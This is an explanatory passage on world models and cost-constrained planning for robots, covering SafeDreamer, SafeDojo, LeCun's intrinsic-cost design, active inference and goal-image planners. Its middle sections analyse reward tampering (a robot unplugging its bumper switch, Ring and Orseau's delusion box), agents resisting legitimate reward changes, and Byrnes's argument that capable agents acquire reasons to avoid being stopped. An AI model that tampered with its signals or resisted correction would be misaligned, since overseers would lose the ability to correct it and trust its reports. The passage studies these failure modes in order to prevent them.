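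A program converts the rise in pressure into a number between 0 and 1, called the pain gain. The gain is 0 below 6 hectopascals, 0.35 at 12, and 1 at 20 or more, and it rises smoothly between these points. A press of 16 hectopascals, for example, gives 0.675. Any press above 6 hectopascals also triggers a reflex that interrupts the task and moves the arm away.

The reflex comes after contact, so it cannot prevent the contact. A robot could record the pain gain and learn to predict it, although Babayeva and colleagues did not test this. Such a graded signal would let a predictor distinguish light contact from a hard impact. The paper also reviews earlier hardware that encodes touch as electrical spikes like those of nerve cells, and networks that use such spikes to learn to predict injury.

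### World models with a limit on cost

The navigation systems look only a few seconds ahead. To account for later harm, a world model can have a cost output, which predicts the harm at each step, and a cost critic, which predicts the total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the cost critic as an ordinary critic with costs in place of rewards. Like the separate pain outputs in Schmidhuber's 1990 critic, the cost critic keeps harm out of the reward total.

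Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added both parts to Dreamer 3. One version of their agent plans at every step:

1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each.
2. It scales the predicted cost up to the length of a whole episode and compares it with a limit.
3. If enough sequences are below the limit, it discards the others and ranks the rest by reward. If not, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.
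4. It samples new sequences around the best ones, and after six rounds carries out the first action.

If there are enough safe alternatives, a high predicted reward therefore cannot make up for exceeding the limit. With a limit of 2 for an episode of 1,000 steps, a 15-step sequence must have a predicted cost below 0.03.

Another version trains a policy on imagined rollouts, which avoids the delay of planning. The team compared it with the original Dreamer 3 on two simulated driving tasks, one that penalizes skidding and one that penalizes hitting barriers.

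| Task | Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skidding | Dreamer 3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Skidding | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Barriers | Dreamer 3 | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| Barriers | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

Avoiding harm reduced the reward by less than 2% in the first task and by about a fifth in the second. Dreamer 3 was not trained to avoid costs, so a fairer comparison is with LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also has a world model and a cost limit. On five navigation tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned similar rewards to LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost.

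Huang and colleagues also tested an agent that learned from reward minus a penalty. In simulated traffic, it reached its destination in 72% of runs with an average cost of 14.1, while SafeDreamer always arrived and had a cost of 2.2. But the first agent also lacked a world model, so the result does not show how much keeping cost separate from reward contributed.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this approach to robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions. Its world model generates video of what would happen, and a classifier scores the predicted frames for success. A separate safety head uses the current latent state and the planned actions to predict the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. A trajectory's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a short dangerous stretch still raises the score when the rest of the trajectory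 is safe.

On simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object, the trained arm completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. With obstacles farther away, which the arm had not encountered in training, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.5%. Removing the safety head lowered the safe success rate on one task from 48% to 38%.

### How the multiplier adjusts

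Many of these agents enforce the limit by subtracting the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight that changes during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. In SafeDojo, the rule for the multiplier η (eta) is

η ← max(0, η + α × (average cost − d)),

where d is the limit and α the step size. The multiplier grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

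With p = 0.2, no fixed penalty for collisions, and a limit of 0.1 collisions per run, the two-route robot starts by taking the short route, which is worth 6(1 − p) − 2p = 4.4 without a penalty. It averages 0.2 collisions per run, so with a step size of 10 the multiplier rises by 1 at each update. Once the multiplier passes 12, the short route scores less than 4.4 − 0.2 × 12 = 2, and the robot switches to the long route. Collisions then drop to 0, the multiplier falls by 1 at each update, and the robot soon returns to the short route and keeps alternating between the two.

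SafeDreamer's planner can also use a multiplier, set by a rule borrowed from industrial controllers. The rule adds three terms: how far the last episode's cost was above the limit, how much excess has built up over time, and how much the cost has just risen. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes this kind of rule as more responsive than the simple one. It also covers methods without a multiplier, including one that trains the agent to increase reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce cost otherwise.

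SafeDojo's results show that the designer still has to choose an adjustable multiplier's starting value carefully. On one task, the arm succeeded safely in 38% of attempts when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With a step size of 0.05 and a limit of 0.2, each update could raise the multiplier by at most 0.04 or lower it by at most 0.01. Fixing the multiplier at 0.3, instead of adjusting it from that value, barely changed the rate of safe success, from 48% to 46%, and raised the overall success rate from 60% to 68%.

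### Thresholds, caution and unlabelled harms

Critics can object that a limit is as arbitrary as a penalty. The usual limit in one family of navigation tests is a cost of 25 per episode, while Huang and colleagues used 2. They avoided 0 because the model predicts a small cost even when the agent is completely safe, so the planner might never find an action sequence that meets the limit.

But a limit has a clearer meaning than a penalty. A designer can decide to allow a robot at most one collision in ten runs without knowing how much the robot's time is worth. In the two-route example, any collision penalty above 12 makes the robot take the long route. If each step subtracted 2 from the reward instead of 1, the penalty would have to exceed 34 to have the same effect, but the limit of 0.1 collisions per run could stay the same.

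However, limiting average collisions or damage does not make every run safe. The alternating robot meets its limit of 0.1 collisions per run but still has a one-in-five chance of a collision whenever it takes the short route. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that common methods of this kind give no guarantee for individual runs, and that estimation errors can push even the average above the limit. It describes adding a recovery policy, which takes over from the main policy when the predicted risk is high.

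Too much caution can also stop a robot from doing anything useful. The forest drone stops and turns on the spot when it sees only narrow gaps, and Kahn and colleagues warned in 2017 that overly pessimistic uncertainty estimates would leave a robot permanently slow. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues penalise risk above a threshold instead of forbidding it, which lets the robot accept some risk to make progress. Their robot was faster and safer than its predecessor, so better predictions can reduce the need for caution.

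The hardest objection to answer is that separate predictors miss harms that nobody has labelled. BADGR can learn only about events that it has experienced and its sensors can measure. If a thorn bush scratches its camera lens without slowing it down, the program records no harm, and the planner will treat the bush as safe. Predicting harm separately does not solve this problem, which a combined reward would also have.

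Simulation can supply some of the missing experience. SafeDojo's safety head learned from 750 simulated collisions for each group of tasks, and the real arm needed no recordings of unsafe behaviour. Other methods use human or machine judgement in place of a sensor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost from preferences between examples of behaviour, so nobody has to write a rule defining harm. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving agent in a Dreamer 3 world model with safety guidance from a vision-language model. A person or a model may recognise a scratched lens as damage, but only if the scratch is visible in what they are shown.

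## Fixed costs, learned critics and tampering with the signal

If a robot learns what counts as harm from examples or from another model, further training can change its standard. To prevent this, some researchers would have designers fix what counts as harm and let the agent learn only to anticipate it. The best-known plan of this kind is by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), describes a complete agent but reports no experiments.

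### Present discomfort and expected discomfort

LeCun's agent acts to keep a single number low. He calls this number energy and describes it as the agent's discomfort. A cost module computes it as the sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is the current state or one that the world model predicts. IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures discomfort in that state. The designers write it, and training does not change it. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost of later states.

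Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms. For a robot, the terms of the intrinsic cost might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. LeCun also suggests terms for things the agent should seek, such as standing upright, new situations or human company.

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost with pain and hunger, and the critic with fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome. In the two-route example, a cost of 20 at collision would correspond to pain, and the critic's rising cost prediction as the robot nears the blind corner would correspond to fear. He expects such agents to have "the equivalent of emotions", although the design requires only numerical costs and predictions.

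The world model learns from observation how states change, without any reward. LeCun argues that an agent should learn as much as it can by watching, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. The model predicts an abstract description of the next state instead of an image, so it can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

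To train the critic, a memory stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost at each step. The critic then takes an earlier state and learns to predict the cost δ steps later:

loss = ‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

Just before the corner, with δ = 1, one visit in five leads to a cost of 20 and the others to 0, so the critic's prediction converges to 4. LeCun mentions a more elaborate target, the discounted sum of future costs, which would make this an ordinary cost critic. Its predictions would go out of date whenever the policy changed, but the intrinsic cost would not.

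The agent plans with model predictive control, adjusting its actions to lower the sum of C over all the predicted states. Since the critic contributes at every step, this sum can count the same harm more than once. A collision at step 2 adds 20, and a critic that predicted it at step 1 adds up to 20 more. TD-MPC2 and similar planners avoid this by using the critic only after the last imagined step.

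Schmidhuber's pain units also had fixed desired values, but his model had to predict their readings. LeCun's agent calculates the cost from the predicted state, so it can assess an imagined collision without predicting a pain sensor's reading.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent's behaviour collapse or drift. But another module, the configurator, sets the weights of the cost's terms to suit the current task. If it gave the force term a weight of 0, that term would have no effect, even though the term itself was unchanged. LeCun recognises this danger and suggests keeping adjustments to the intrinsic cost simple, because some of its terms are safety guardrails, and adjusting the critic more freely. He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to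 divide a task into subgoals.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

Later systems have taken up LeCun's world model more than his cost module. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a team that includes LeCun, trained a small model on recordings of camera images and actions, with no rewards. An encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a predictor learns to give the next one:

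loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + 0.1 × (penalty for poorly spread latent states)

TD-MPC2's reward and value losses discourage its encoder from giving every observation the same latent state. A model without rewards needs another way to discourage this, so the second term pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired result. The planner encodes the picture as z_g, imagines the outcome of many action sequences, and looks for the one that minimises

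cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the sequence.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same idea to real robot arms. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, the system's encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video. A predictor then learned the effects of actions from about 62 hours of robot recordings, which included no information about tasks or success. In two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box.

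The arm needed subgoals to do this because it planned only one movement ahead, at most about 13 cm. People supplied three pictures in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program switched between them after a set number of steps. In LeCun's design, the configurator chooses such subgoals.

Newer systems plan better. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a policy together with the world model, so that the planner starts from plausible actions instead of random ones. LeWAM reached the goal 93.5% of the time over ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. When the goal was 100 steps away, the averages on four tasks fell to 46.2% for LeWAM and 10.9% for LeWorldModel. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had their model also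 learn to infer the action between two latent states and to match the robot's physical position and motion. It succeeded in 87% to 100% of attempts on three of four tasks.

*VJEPA* (2026) summarises LeCun's proposal as planning without explicit reward modelling. This describes the goal-image planners well, but LeCun's own agent would have a critic that predicts costs. LeWorldModel, V-JEPA 2 and LeWAM have neither a critic of this kind nor a built-in cost for damage. They score plans by how close the last predicted state is to the goal, so a robot that scrapes along a wall on the way gets the same score as one that avoids it.

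A designer could add a cost for every predicted state along the way, but the latent state might lack the information needed to calculate it, as with the puddles that had never affected a robot's rewards. Similarly, a camera image may not show excessive force.

### A distance that works as a critic

Distance between latent states can also be a poor measure of progress. If a wall separates the robot from its goal, the robot may first have to move away from the goal to reach a door, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can get stuck at the wall.

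*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by training the encoder to place states so that the distance between two of them matched the discounted total cost of getting from one to the other. The cost was fixed at 1 for every step spent away from the goal and 0 at the goal, so distance reflected travel time. Of these systems, this is the closest to LeCun's critic because it learns to predict the future total of a fixed cost, though that cost measures delay rather than harm.

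In a simulated room with a wall and a door, the best version of this method succeeded in 71% of 200 trials with small movements and 96% with large ones. The best ordinary JEPA managed 55% and 89%. In mazes the rates were 63% and 54%, a gap that could be due to chance with only 80 trials. Destrade and colleagues note that the learned distances are less reliable far from the goal. Discounting contributes to this because, with γ = 0.9, moving one step closer changes the total by 0.39 when the goal is 10 steps away but by only 0.006 at 50 steps.

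The training method would be risky for predicting harm. Its recordings came from random movement, so the average outcome would be a poor guide to what a good policy could achieve. The loss therefore gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the values when outcomes depend on chance. The correct value just before the blind corner is 1.4, but counting good surprises nine times as much as bad ones would give a prediction of about 6.2, as if the corner were almost safe.

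### Active inference: preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also builds in the agent's preferences from the start, but as probabilities. The agent's model includes a distribution over observations, p̃(o), which gives high probability to those the agent should seek. A robot that should avoid collisions has a model in which a pain reading of 0 is very likely. The agent then acts to make its observations match this distribution.

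To choose between plans, the agent computes the expected free energy G of each one and prefers the lowest:

G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[information gain]

The first term is large if the plan is likely to produce observations that are improbable under p̃. The second term lowers G for plans whose observations would give the agent more information about the state of the world or, in some versions, about how the world works.

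If p̃ gives a collision a probability of 0.01 and no collision 0.99, the penalties for the two outcomes are −ln 0.01 = 4.61 and −ln 0.99 = 0.01. Ignoring travel time, the expected penalty is 0.01 for the long route and 0.2 × 4.61 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.93 for the short route. If the robot thinks the true collision probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, one trip round the corner yields an information gain of about 0.03, which lowers G for the short route to 0.90. The robot still takes the long route, but unlike a robot that only maximises reward, it has some reason to check whether the corner has changed.

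Critics object that this is reward under another name. If we define the reward for an observation as r(o) = ln p̃(o), minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected reward. Conversely, someone who would have set a collision penalty of 20 must instead set a preference that makes a collision e⁻²⁰ times (about two billionths) as probable as an otherwise identical observation without one.

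Supporters have confirmed part of the objection. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference*, identified conditions under which the standard scheme picks reward-maximising actions when planning one step ahead, and a recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. The information term remains distinctive, and supporters regard it as part of a single objective, not a bonus that a programmer adds. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue instead that the term is a separate choice, because the most natural way to extend free energy to future observations would discourage exploration.

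Writing preferences as probabilities also doesn't determine what the robot should have preferences about. If it prefers a pain reading of 0, it can satisfy that preference by tampering with the signal instead of avoiding harm.

### Unplugging the bumper

Suppose a bumper switch triggers the two-route robot's collision penalty, and the robot can spend one step pulling out the switch's cable. A collision on the short route would still end the run, but the robot would no longer receive the −20 penalty. If it unplugs the switch and takes the short route, it gets 10 − 5 = 5 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, an average of 3.4.

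| Plan | Expected reward signal | Expected return if every collision counts |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 2 | 2 |
| Short route | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unplug the switch, then short route | 3.4 | −0.6 |

A planner that maximises the predicted signal therefore unplugs the switch. Its predictions are all correct, so this fault differs from exploiting errors in a world model, and more accurate predictions would not prevent it. A robot whose model did not include the cable could not plan to unplug the switch.

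Few robots today have both a model of their own wiring and the means to reach it. Gaps in a sensor's coverage are a more immediate problem. A robot with a bumper only at the front can reduce its pain signal by reversing round blind corners, and could learn this by trial and error.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed the general case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change its own observations. They asked what several kinds of ideal agent, with unlimited computing power, would do with it.

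An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show the highest reward at every step, and would then only need to survive and keep the box running. An agent that tries to reach a goal would also use the box if it recognises the goal by its observations. So would an agent that tries to predict its observations, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would have reason to avoid relying on the box, since it cannot learn anything about the world from observations it has programmed itself.

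The goal-seeking case applies to robots that plan towards a picture. If the robot put a photograph of the destination in front of its camera, the encoded image could come close to the goal without the robot going anywhere. Ring and Orseau's agents are far more capable than any robot, so their argument identifies behaviour that scores well under an objective but doesn't establish that a robot with limited training would discover it.

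### Scoring the future by today's standard

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between changing the reward function and changing the information it receives. The robot would change the function if it edited the stored collision penalty from 20 to 0, and would change the information if it unplugged the switch. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of what influences what, then look for ways an action could raise the agent's reward through tampering.

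Their remedy for changes to the reward function is to score imagined futures with the function the agent has now. An ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise

E[R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + …],

where R₁ is the reward function in force at step 1, R₂ the one at step 2, and so on. The alternative is to maximise

E[R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + …],

where R₀ is the present function. If editing the penalty takes one step, an ordinary agent expects 3.4 from editing it and taking the short route, as with the cable. By the present function, every collision still costs 20, so the same plan is worth −0.6 and the robot takes the long route.

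This remedy can make an agent resist legitimate changes. Suppose an engineer is about to fit a soft bumper and lower the penalty to 5. The robot predicts that it will then take the short route, which is worth only 0.4 by its present function. If it could block the change by using one extra step, it would keep the long route and get 2 − 1 = 1. Everitt and colleagues describe a second version that ignores such changes when it plans. It assumes that the present function will also choose all of its later actions, so it gains nothing by causing or blocking a change. But it also doesn't prepare for changes that are certain to come.

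Neither version solves the cable problem. If the present reward function takes the bumper reading as its input, unplugging the switch still gives an expected 3.4. The function has to score the predicted state, such as contact with a wall, instead of the predicted reading. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), and Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar proposal in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the state. LeCun also computes his intrinsic cost from states.

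The remedy works only if the model can distinguish a collision from a bumper reading. If the bumper switch was the only evidence of collisions in the training data, the model may treat "no signal" as "no contact", and the robot will again gain by unplugging the switch. A second sensor can help the model distinguish them. BADGR, for example, detected off-road collisions from a sudden drop in motion, which a collision would still cause with the bumper unplugged.

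Further learning after the cable is disconnected could also undo the remedy. The new recordings would show crashes with a bumper reading of 0, and the model might learn that walls cause no contact. LeCun's critic would be vulnerable too, because it learns from costs that the agent computed from perceived states. If perception misses the collision, the memory stores a cost of 0 and the critic learns that the corner is safe.

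### A simulated body that amplified its own signal

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, October 2026) simulates what can happen when training rewards an internal signal. The simulated body has an energy reserve, tissue that can be damaged, and receptors that respond to the damage. Activity brings in energy but also strains injured tissue, and repairs use energy.

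The body's responsiveness measures how strongly its actions depend on its internal settings. Balduzzi defines valence as the rate at which the logarithm of responsiveness changes through internal signals, such as those from the receptors. He proposes this as a theory of what it is to feel good or bad, but the result below requires only that valence be a number.

Training adjusted how the receptors' signals affect activity throughout the body, a setting called the gain. Balduzzi compared two objectives, which in simplified form are

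sustain the body: Σ log(energy × tissue)

raise responsiveness: Σ log(energy × tissue × gain).

With the first objective, the body learned to protect the injured part and rest, and it lost less tissue than an untrained body. Valence fell when the injury occurred, and fell further when repairs required more energy. With the second objective, the body learned to become more active everywhere when injured. Valence rose at first, but then the energy reserve collapsed, the body lost the tissue, and total valence ended far below that of the other bodies.

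The collapse depends on how Balduzzi set up the energy supply. Average activity y brings in y − y²/2 units of energy, which peaks at y = 1, falls to 0 at y = 2 and is negative beyond that. Training pushed the body-wide gain to the highest value the program allowed, so an injury could drive activity well past the point where it brought in any energy. The simulation therefore illustrates the failure but doesn't show how often a real robot would fail in this way. An outside training procedure changed the gain because the gain was part of the objective, and the body did not plan to tamper with anything.

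In an experiment closer to the unplugged bumper, Balduzzi removed the receptors. Injuries then no longer changed valence, but the body lost more tissue because it no longer pulled the injured part away from danger. The objective that kept the body intact measured energy and tissue directly, much as Hibbard proposed measuring states instead of readings.

### Byrnes's objections to LeCun's plan

A cost can also be wrong even if it is impossible to tamper with. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher, makes this a central point of *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks an architecture like LeCun's could lead to very capable AI, but he disputes the claim that its intrinsic cost would make such AI controllable and kind.

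Some of the proposed terms could make an agent harder to control. An agent that minimises a cost for low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. An agent that minimises pain has a reason to prevent people from causing it, and one that seeks novelty has a reason to escape a dull task. Byrnes argues that removing these three terms would not be enough, because almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to keep itself running and gain control of its situation. The agent may also need curiosity to learn well.

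LeCun's social terms are meant to have the opposite effect, for example by lowering the cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby people. He does not explain how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network would learn to reproduce the ratings, and the designers would freeze this network inside the intrinsic cost. An agent could then achieve a very low cost by keeping people permanently drugged and grateful.

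Byrnes identifies two problems with the design. The frozen network has to rate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. A planner makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever gets the lowest cost, including cases that the network or critic misjudges. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that edits films of happy people until odd textures in the image produce extreme scores. Freezing the network would also prevent its mistakes from being corrected.

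He does not claim the problem is insoluble. People are sometimes kind, so some set of built-in drives can evidently produce kindness, though kindness might also require growing up in a human body and community. Since no one knows how to write such drives down, he thinks researchers should solve this problem before developing the rest of the architecture.

These objections matter most for agents that can make long, inventive plans. A delivery robot that plans only a few seconds ahead can respond to a low battery only by driving to its charger. Its designers have more reason to worry about a bumper that covers only one side than about these objections.

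### Replies in the discussion

Some readers of Byrnes's post defended parts of LeCun's plan or suggested changes. One proposed that the network should learn from video how a typical person would feel, instead of relying only on hand-labelled frames. Byrnes replied that good practice would already include such training, and that it did not solve the hard part. Another suggested that the target should be how people today would judge the outcome if they were properly informed and free from manipulation. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to improve on LeCun's brief description, but said he knew of no version that gives strong reason to expect a safe result.

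One commenter doubted that making the module physically unchangeable would be enough, because an agent could still alter its senses or memories, or avoid ever seeing the harm it causes. This is the same problem as with the bumper cable, and it would remain even if the cost itself were perfect.

The most technical reply was that the intrinsic cost receives latent states, not raw video. This matches LeCun's paper and might make tricks with odd textures less effective. Byrnes accepted that the frozen network might then generalise better, but objected that people would have to label latent states they may not understand. He added that if the world model keeps learning, the meaning of its latent states can change while the cost function stays the same, so a number that once indicated contact with a wall might later indicate something else.

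A defender answered that the world model could learn slowly enough for people and safeguards to adjust, and that separate networks could translate its states into text. But a slow model would also be slow to learn about new dangers. V-JEPA 2 goes further and freezes its encoder before learning from robot data. A fixed cost computed from the encoder's output would keep its meaning, but the encoder could never learn to represent a new kind of damage.

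## Whether planning needs accurate sensory predictions

A planner compares actions, so its world model has to rank them correctly. Suppose a robot considers three paths that pass 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres from a wall. One model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 metres, which is 0.3 metres too high for every path but in the right order. Another predicts 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 metres. Its mean squared error is lower (0.082 compared with 0.090), but it ranks the path closest to the wall as the safest.

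Both sides of the dispute can accept this. One side wants a model to predict everything, and expects accurate predictions to give correct rankings for any task. The other would train the model only on value, following the principle of value equivalence, and expects better rankings if training aims at them directly. Experiments from 2026 partly support each side.

### Training on the number of steps to a goal

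VPFlow, the planner that Hu and Xu built, learns from recordings that contain no rewards. It then has to reach any goal that a user specifies with an image or a set of sensor readings. In this setting, values are unusually easy to calculate. Any later moment in a recording can serve as the goal for an earlier one, because the robot did get there. If every step before the goal has a reward of −1, the return from a state d steps before it is

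R(d) = −(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵈ) ÷ (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the critic's target is −9.6 at 10 steps from the goal and −39.5 at 50 steps. The formula needs only the step count, so this target is fixed, unlike the target in temporal-difference learning.

An encoder turns the observation and the goal into latent states. From the current latent state and the next 16 recorded actions, a dynamics network predicts the 16 latent states that follow. The loss is

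loss = average over h of [V(ẑₕ, z_g) − Rₕ]²,

where ẑₕ is the latent state predicted h steps ahead, z_g is the encoded goal, and Rₕ is the return from the state that the robot reached at that step. If the goal is 50 steps away, the latent state predicted for 10 steps ahead should have a value of R(40) = −33.1. Nothing in the loss compares that latent state with the real observation.

This target is still demanding because the dynamics network does not receive the goal, so the same predicted state has to give the right value for every goal. On a map, the distances to three landmarks that are not in a line are enough to fix a position. Similarly, a model that predicts the right values for many goals must retain much of the information about the robot's situation, and more than a model for a single reward would need.

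These values measure delay rather than harm, as does the cost that Destrade and colleagues used. They also reflect how long the recorded robot took, not how long the shortest route would take.

### How much of the gain comes from the planner

VPFlow's policy network turns random noise into a block of 16 actions similar to those in the recordings. The planner varies the noise instead of the actions, runs each resulting block through the model, and searches for the block with the largest predicted gain in value. On most tasks, the robot carries out three actions and then plans again.

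Hu and Xu tested VPFlow on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks such as crossing mazes, moving cubes and solving button puzzles. They compared it with five methods that use no world model. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | 17 datasets with state readings | 13 datasets with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without a world model | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| VPFlow without search | 32.9% | 21.6% |
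| VPFlow with search | 63.2% | 37.6% |

Without its search, VPFlow did no better than the best earlier method on state readings and did worse on images. Across all 30 datasets, it succeeded 28.0% of the time without search and 52.1% with its own search. Success dropped to 10.0% when the planner searched by varying the actions directly, probably because this search found unfamiliar actions that the model overrated.

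Hu and Xu chose the search settings separately for each dataset based on success rate, which may have inflated the results. With camera images, VPFlow did worse than the best earlier method in the mazes (61.0% against 68.2%) and on the puzzles (18.3% against 28.2%).

Three planners that learn to predict latent states, LeWorldModel, TD-MPC2 and the similar PLDM, scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets. These scores are not strong evidence against state prediction, because all three planners search directly over actions, and VPFlow's own model also did very badly when it searched that way.

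### Changing the training target

A better test is to keep the planner and change what the model learns. Hu and Xu trained a second version of the model with an added penalty for differences between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real one. This reduced the latent error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, depending on the dataset, but the success rate did not improve on any of the four datasets. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on a task with a drawer, a window and other objects, and from 79.2% to zero on a task that involved moving a single cube using camera images.

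The zero arose because the encoder, without a term like LeWorldModel's to keep latent states spread out, collapsed to states that were trivial to predict and useless for planning. Low latent error therefore does not mean that a model predicts its sensors well. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in LeWorldModel. Removing the part of its loss that prevents collapse made the error about ten thousand times smaller, and success fell on all four of the paper's tasks.

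When Hu and Xu added a similar safeguard, the state-predicting version improved but still did worse than VPFlow. They used LeWorldModel's setting for the safeguard's strength, which may not have been the best for their model.

The drop from 78.4% to 28.0% is the best evidence that the training target itself matters. On that task the model received state readings directly and had no encoder to train, so collapse cannot explain the drop. But the two versions' critics also trained on different data. VPFlow's critic trained on predicted states, the kind it later scores during planning, while the other critic trained only on real states. A fairer test would have trained both critics on predicted states.

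### A new cost for an unchanged model

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, kept a state-predicting model fixed and changed only how the planner scored its predictions. The model was a reproduction of LeWorldModel that had learned without rewards to predict movement through two rooms joined by a door. With the usual score, the squared distance between latent states, the planner reached 26% of goals 100 steps away.

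The predictions were accurate enough for the task. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The problem was the cost function, which stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell slightly beyond 120, so a robot far from its goal could lower its cost by moving farther away.

Singh trained a small network to predict how many steps separate two recorded frames, much like VPFlow's critic, and had the planner minimize that prediction. The unchanged model then reached 49 of the 50 distant goals (98%). It reached 88% when the planner instead minimized the straight-line distance between positions recovered from the latent states. The step predictions were a less accurate measure of distance, but they were about 24% higher for points on opposite sides of the wall, so they reflected the need to go through the door.

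This result shows that a model trained to predict states without any rewards can still support good planning if a suitable critic is added later. Prediction accuracy still mattered, however. Singh repeated the test with the LeWorldModel team's own trained model, which made larger prediction errors. The step-counting network was off by an average of 10.4 steps on real frames and 18.0 on imagined ones. Training it on imagined frames as well reduced its error on those frames to 8.2 steps, but the planner still reached only 34% of the goals, compared with 70% using the position-based cost and 14% using the original cost. These results come from one simple environment, with one training run per model.

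Min and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures by giving planners the encoding of what really happened instead of the model's prediction. This raised the correlation between LeWorldModel's ranking and the correct one from 0.19 to 0.63 in an object-pushing task, so prediction errors had caused much of the problem. In a block-moving task, the ranking remained nearly useless for all five kinds of model tested, because the fault lay in the cost function and better predictions would not have helped.

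They also split prediction error into a part shared by all the candidate actions and a part that differs between them. In the example with the three paths, the first model's error is entirely shared. Across four kinds of model and four tasks, the shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting the part that differs improved the choice of actions more, even though it left more total error. In a separate test of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so the better part to correct varies.

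### The same total error with different results

These studies compare trained models, which differ in many ways at once. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, instead controlled where the errors occurred. In their gridworld, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The six irrelevant numbers describe a colour, a bit that switches on and off like a light, and two moving distractions.

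The team made 48 artificial models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules, and trained seven neural networks. For each model, they measured the prediction error over ten steps,

error = average over steps of Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²,

where ŝⱼ and sⱼ are the predicted and actual values of number j. With equal weights wⱼ, this is the total error. If the weights are zero for the six irrelevant numbers, it is the decision-relevant error.

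Over all 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. The contrast is clearest in individual models:

| Model | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules without added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Small errors in the relevant numbers also did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. Success stayed at 97% with noise of 0.1 squares per step, but fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3.

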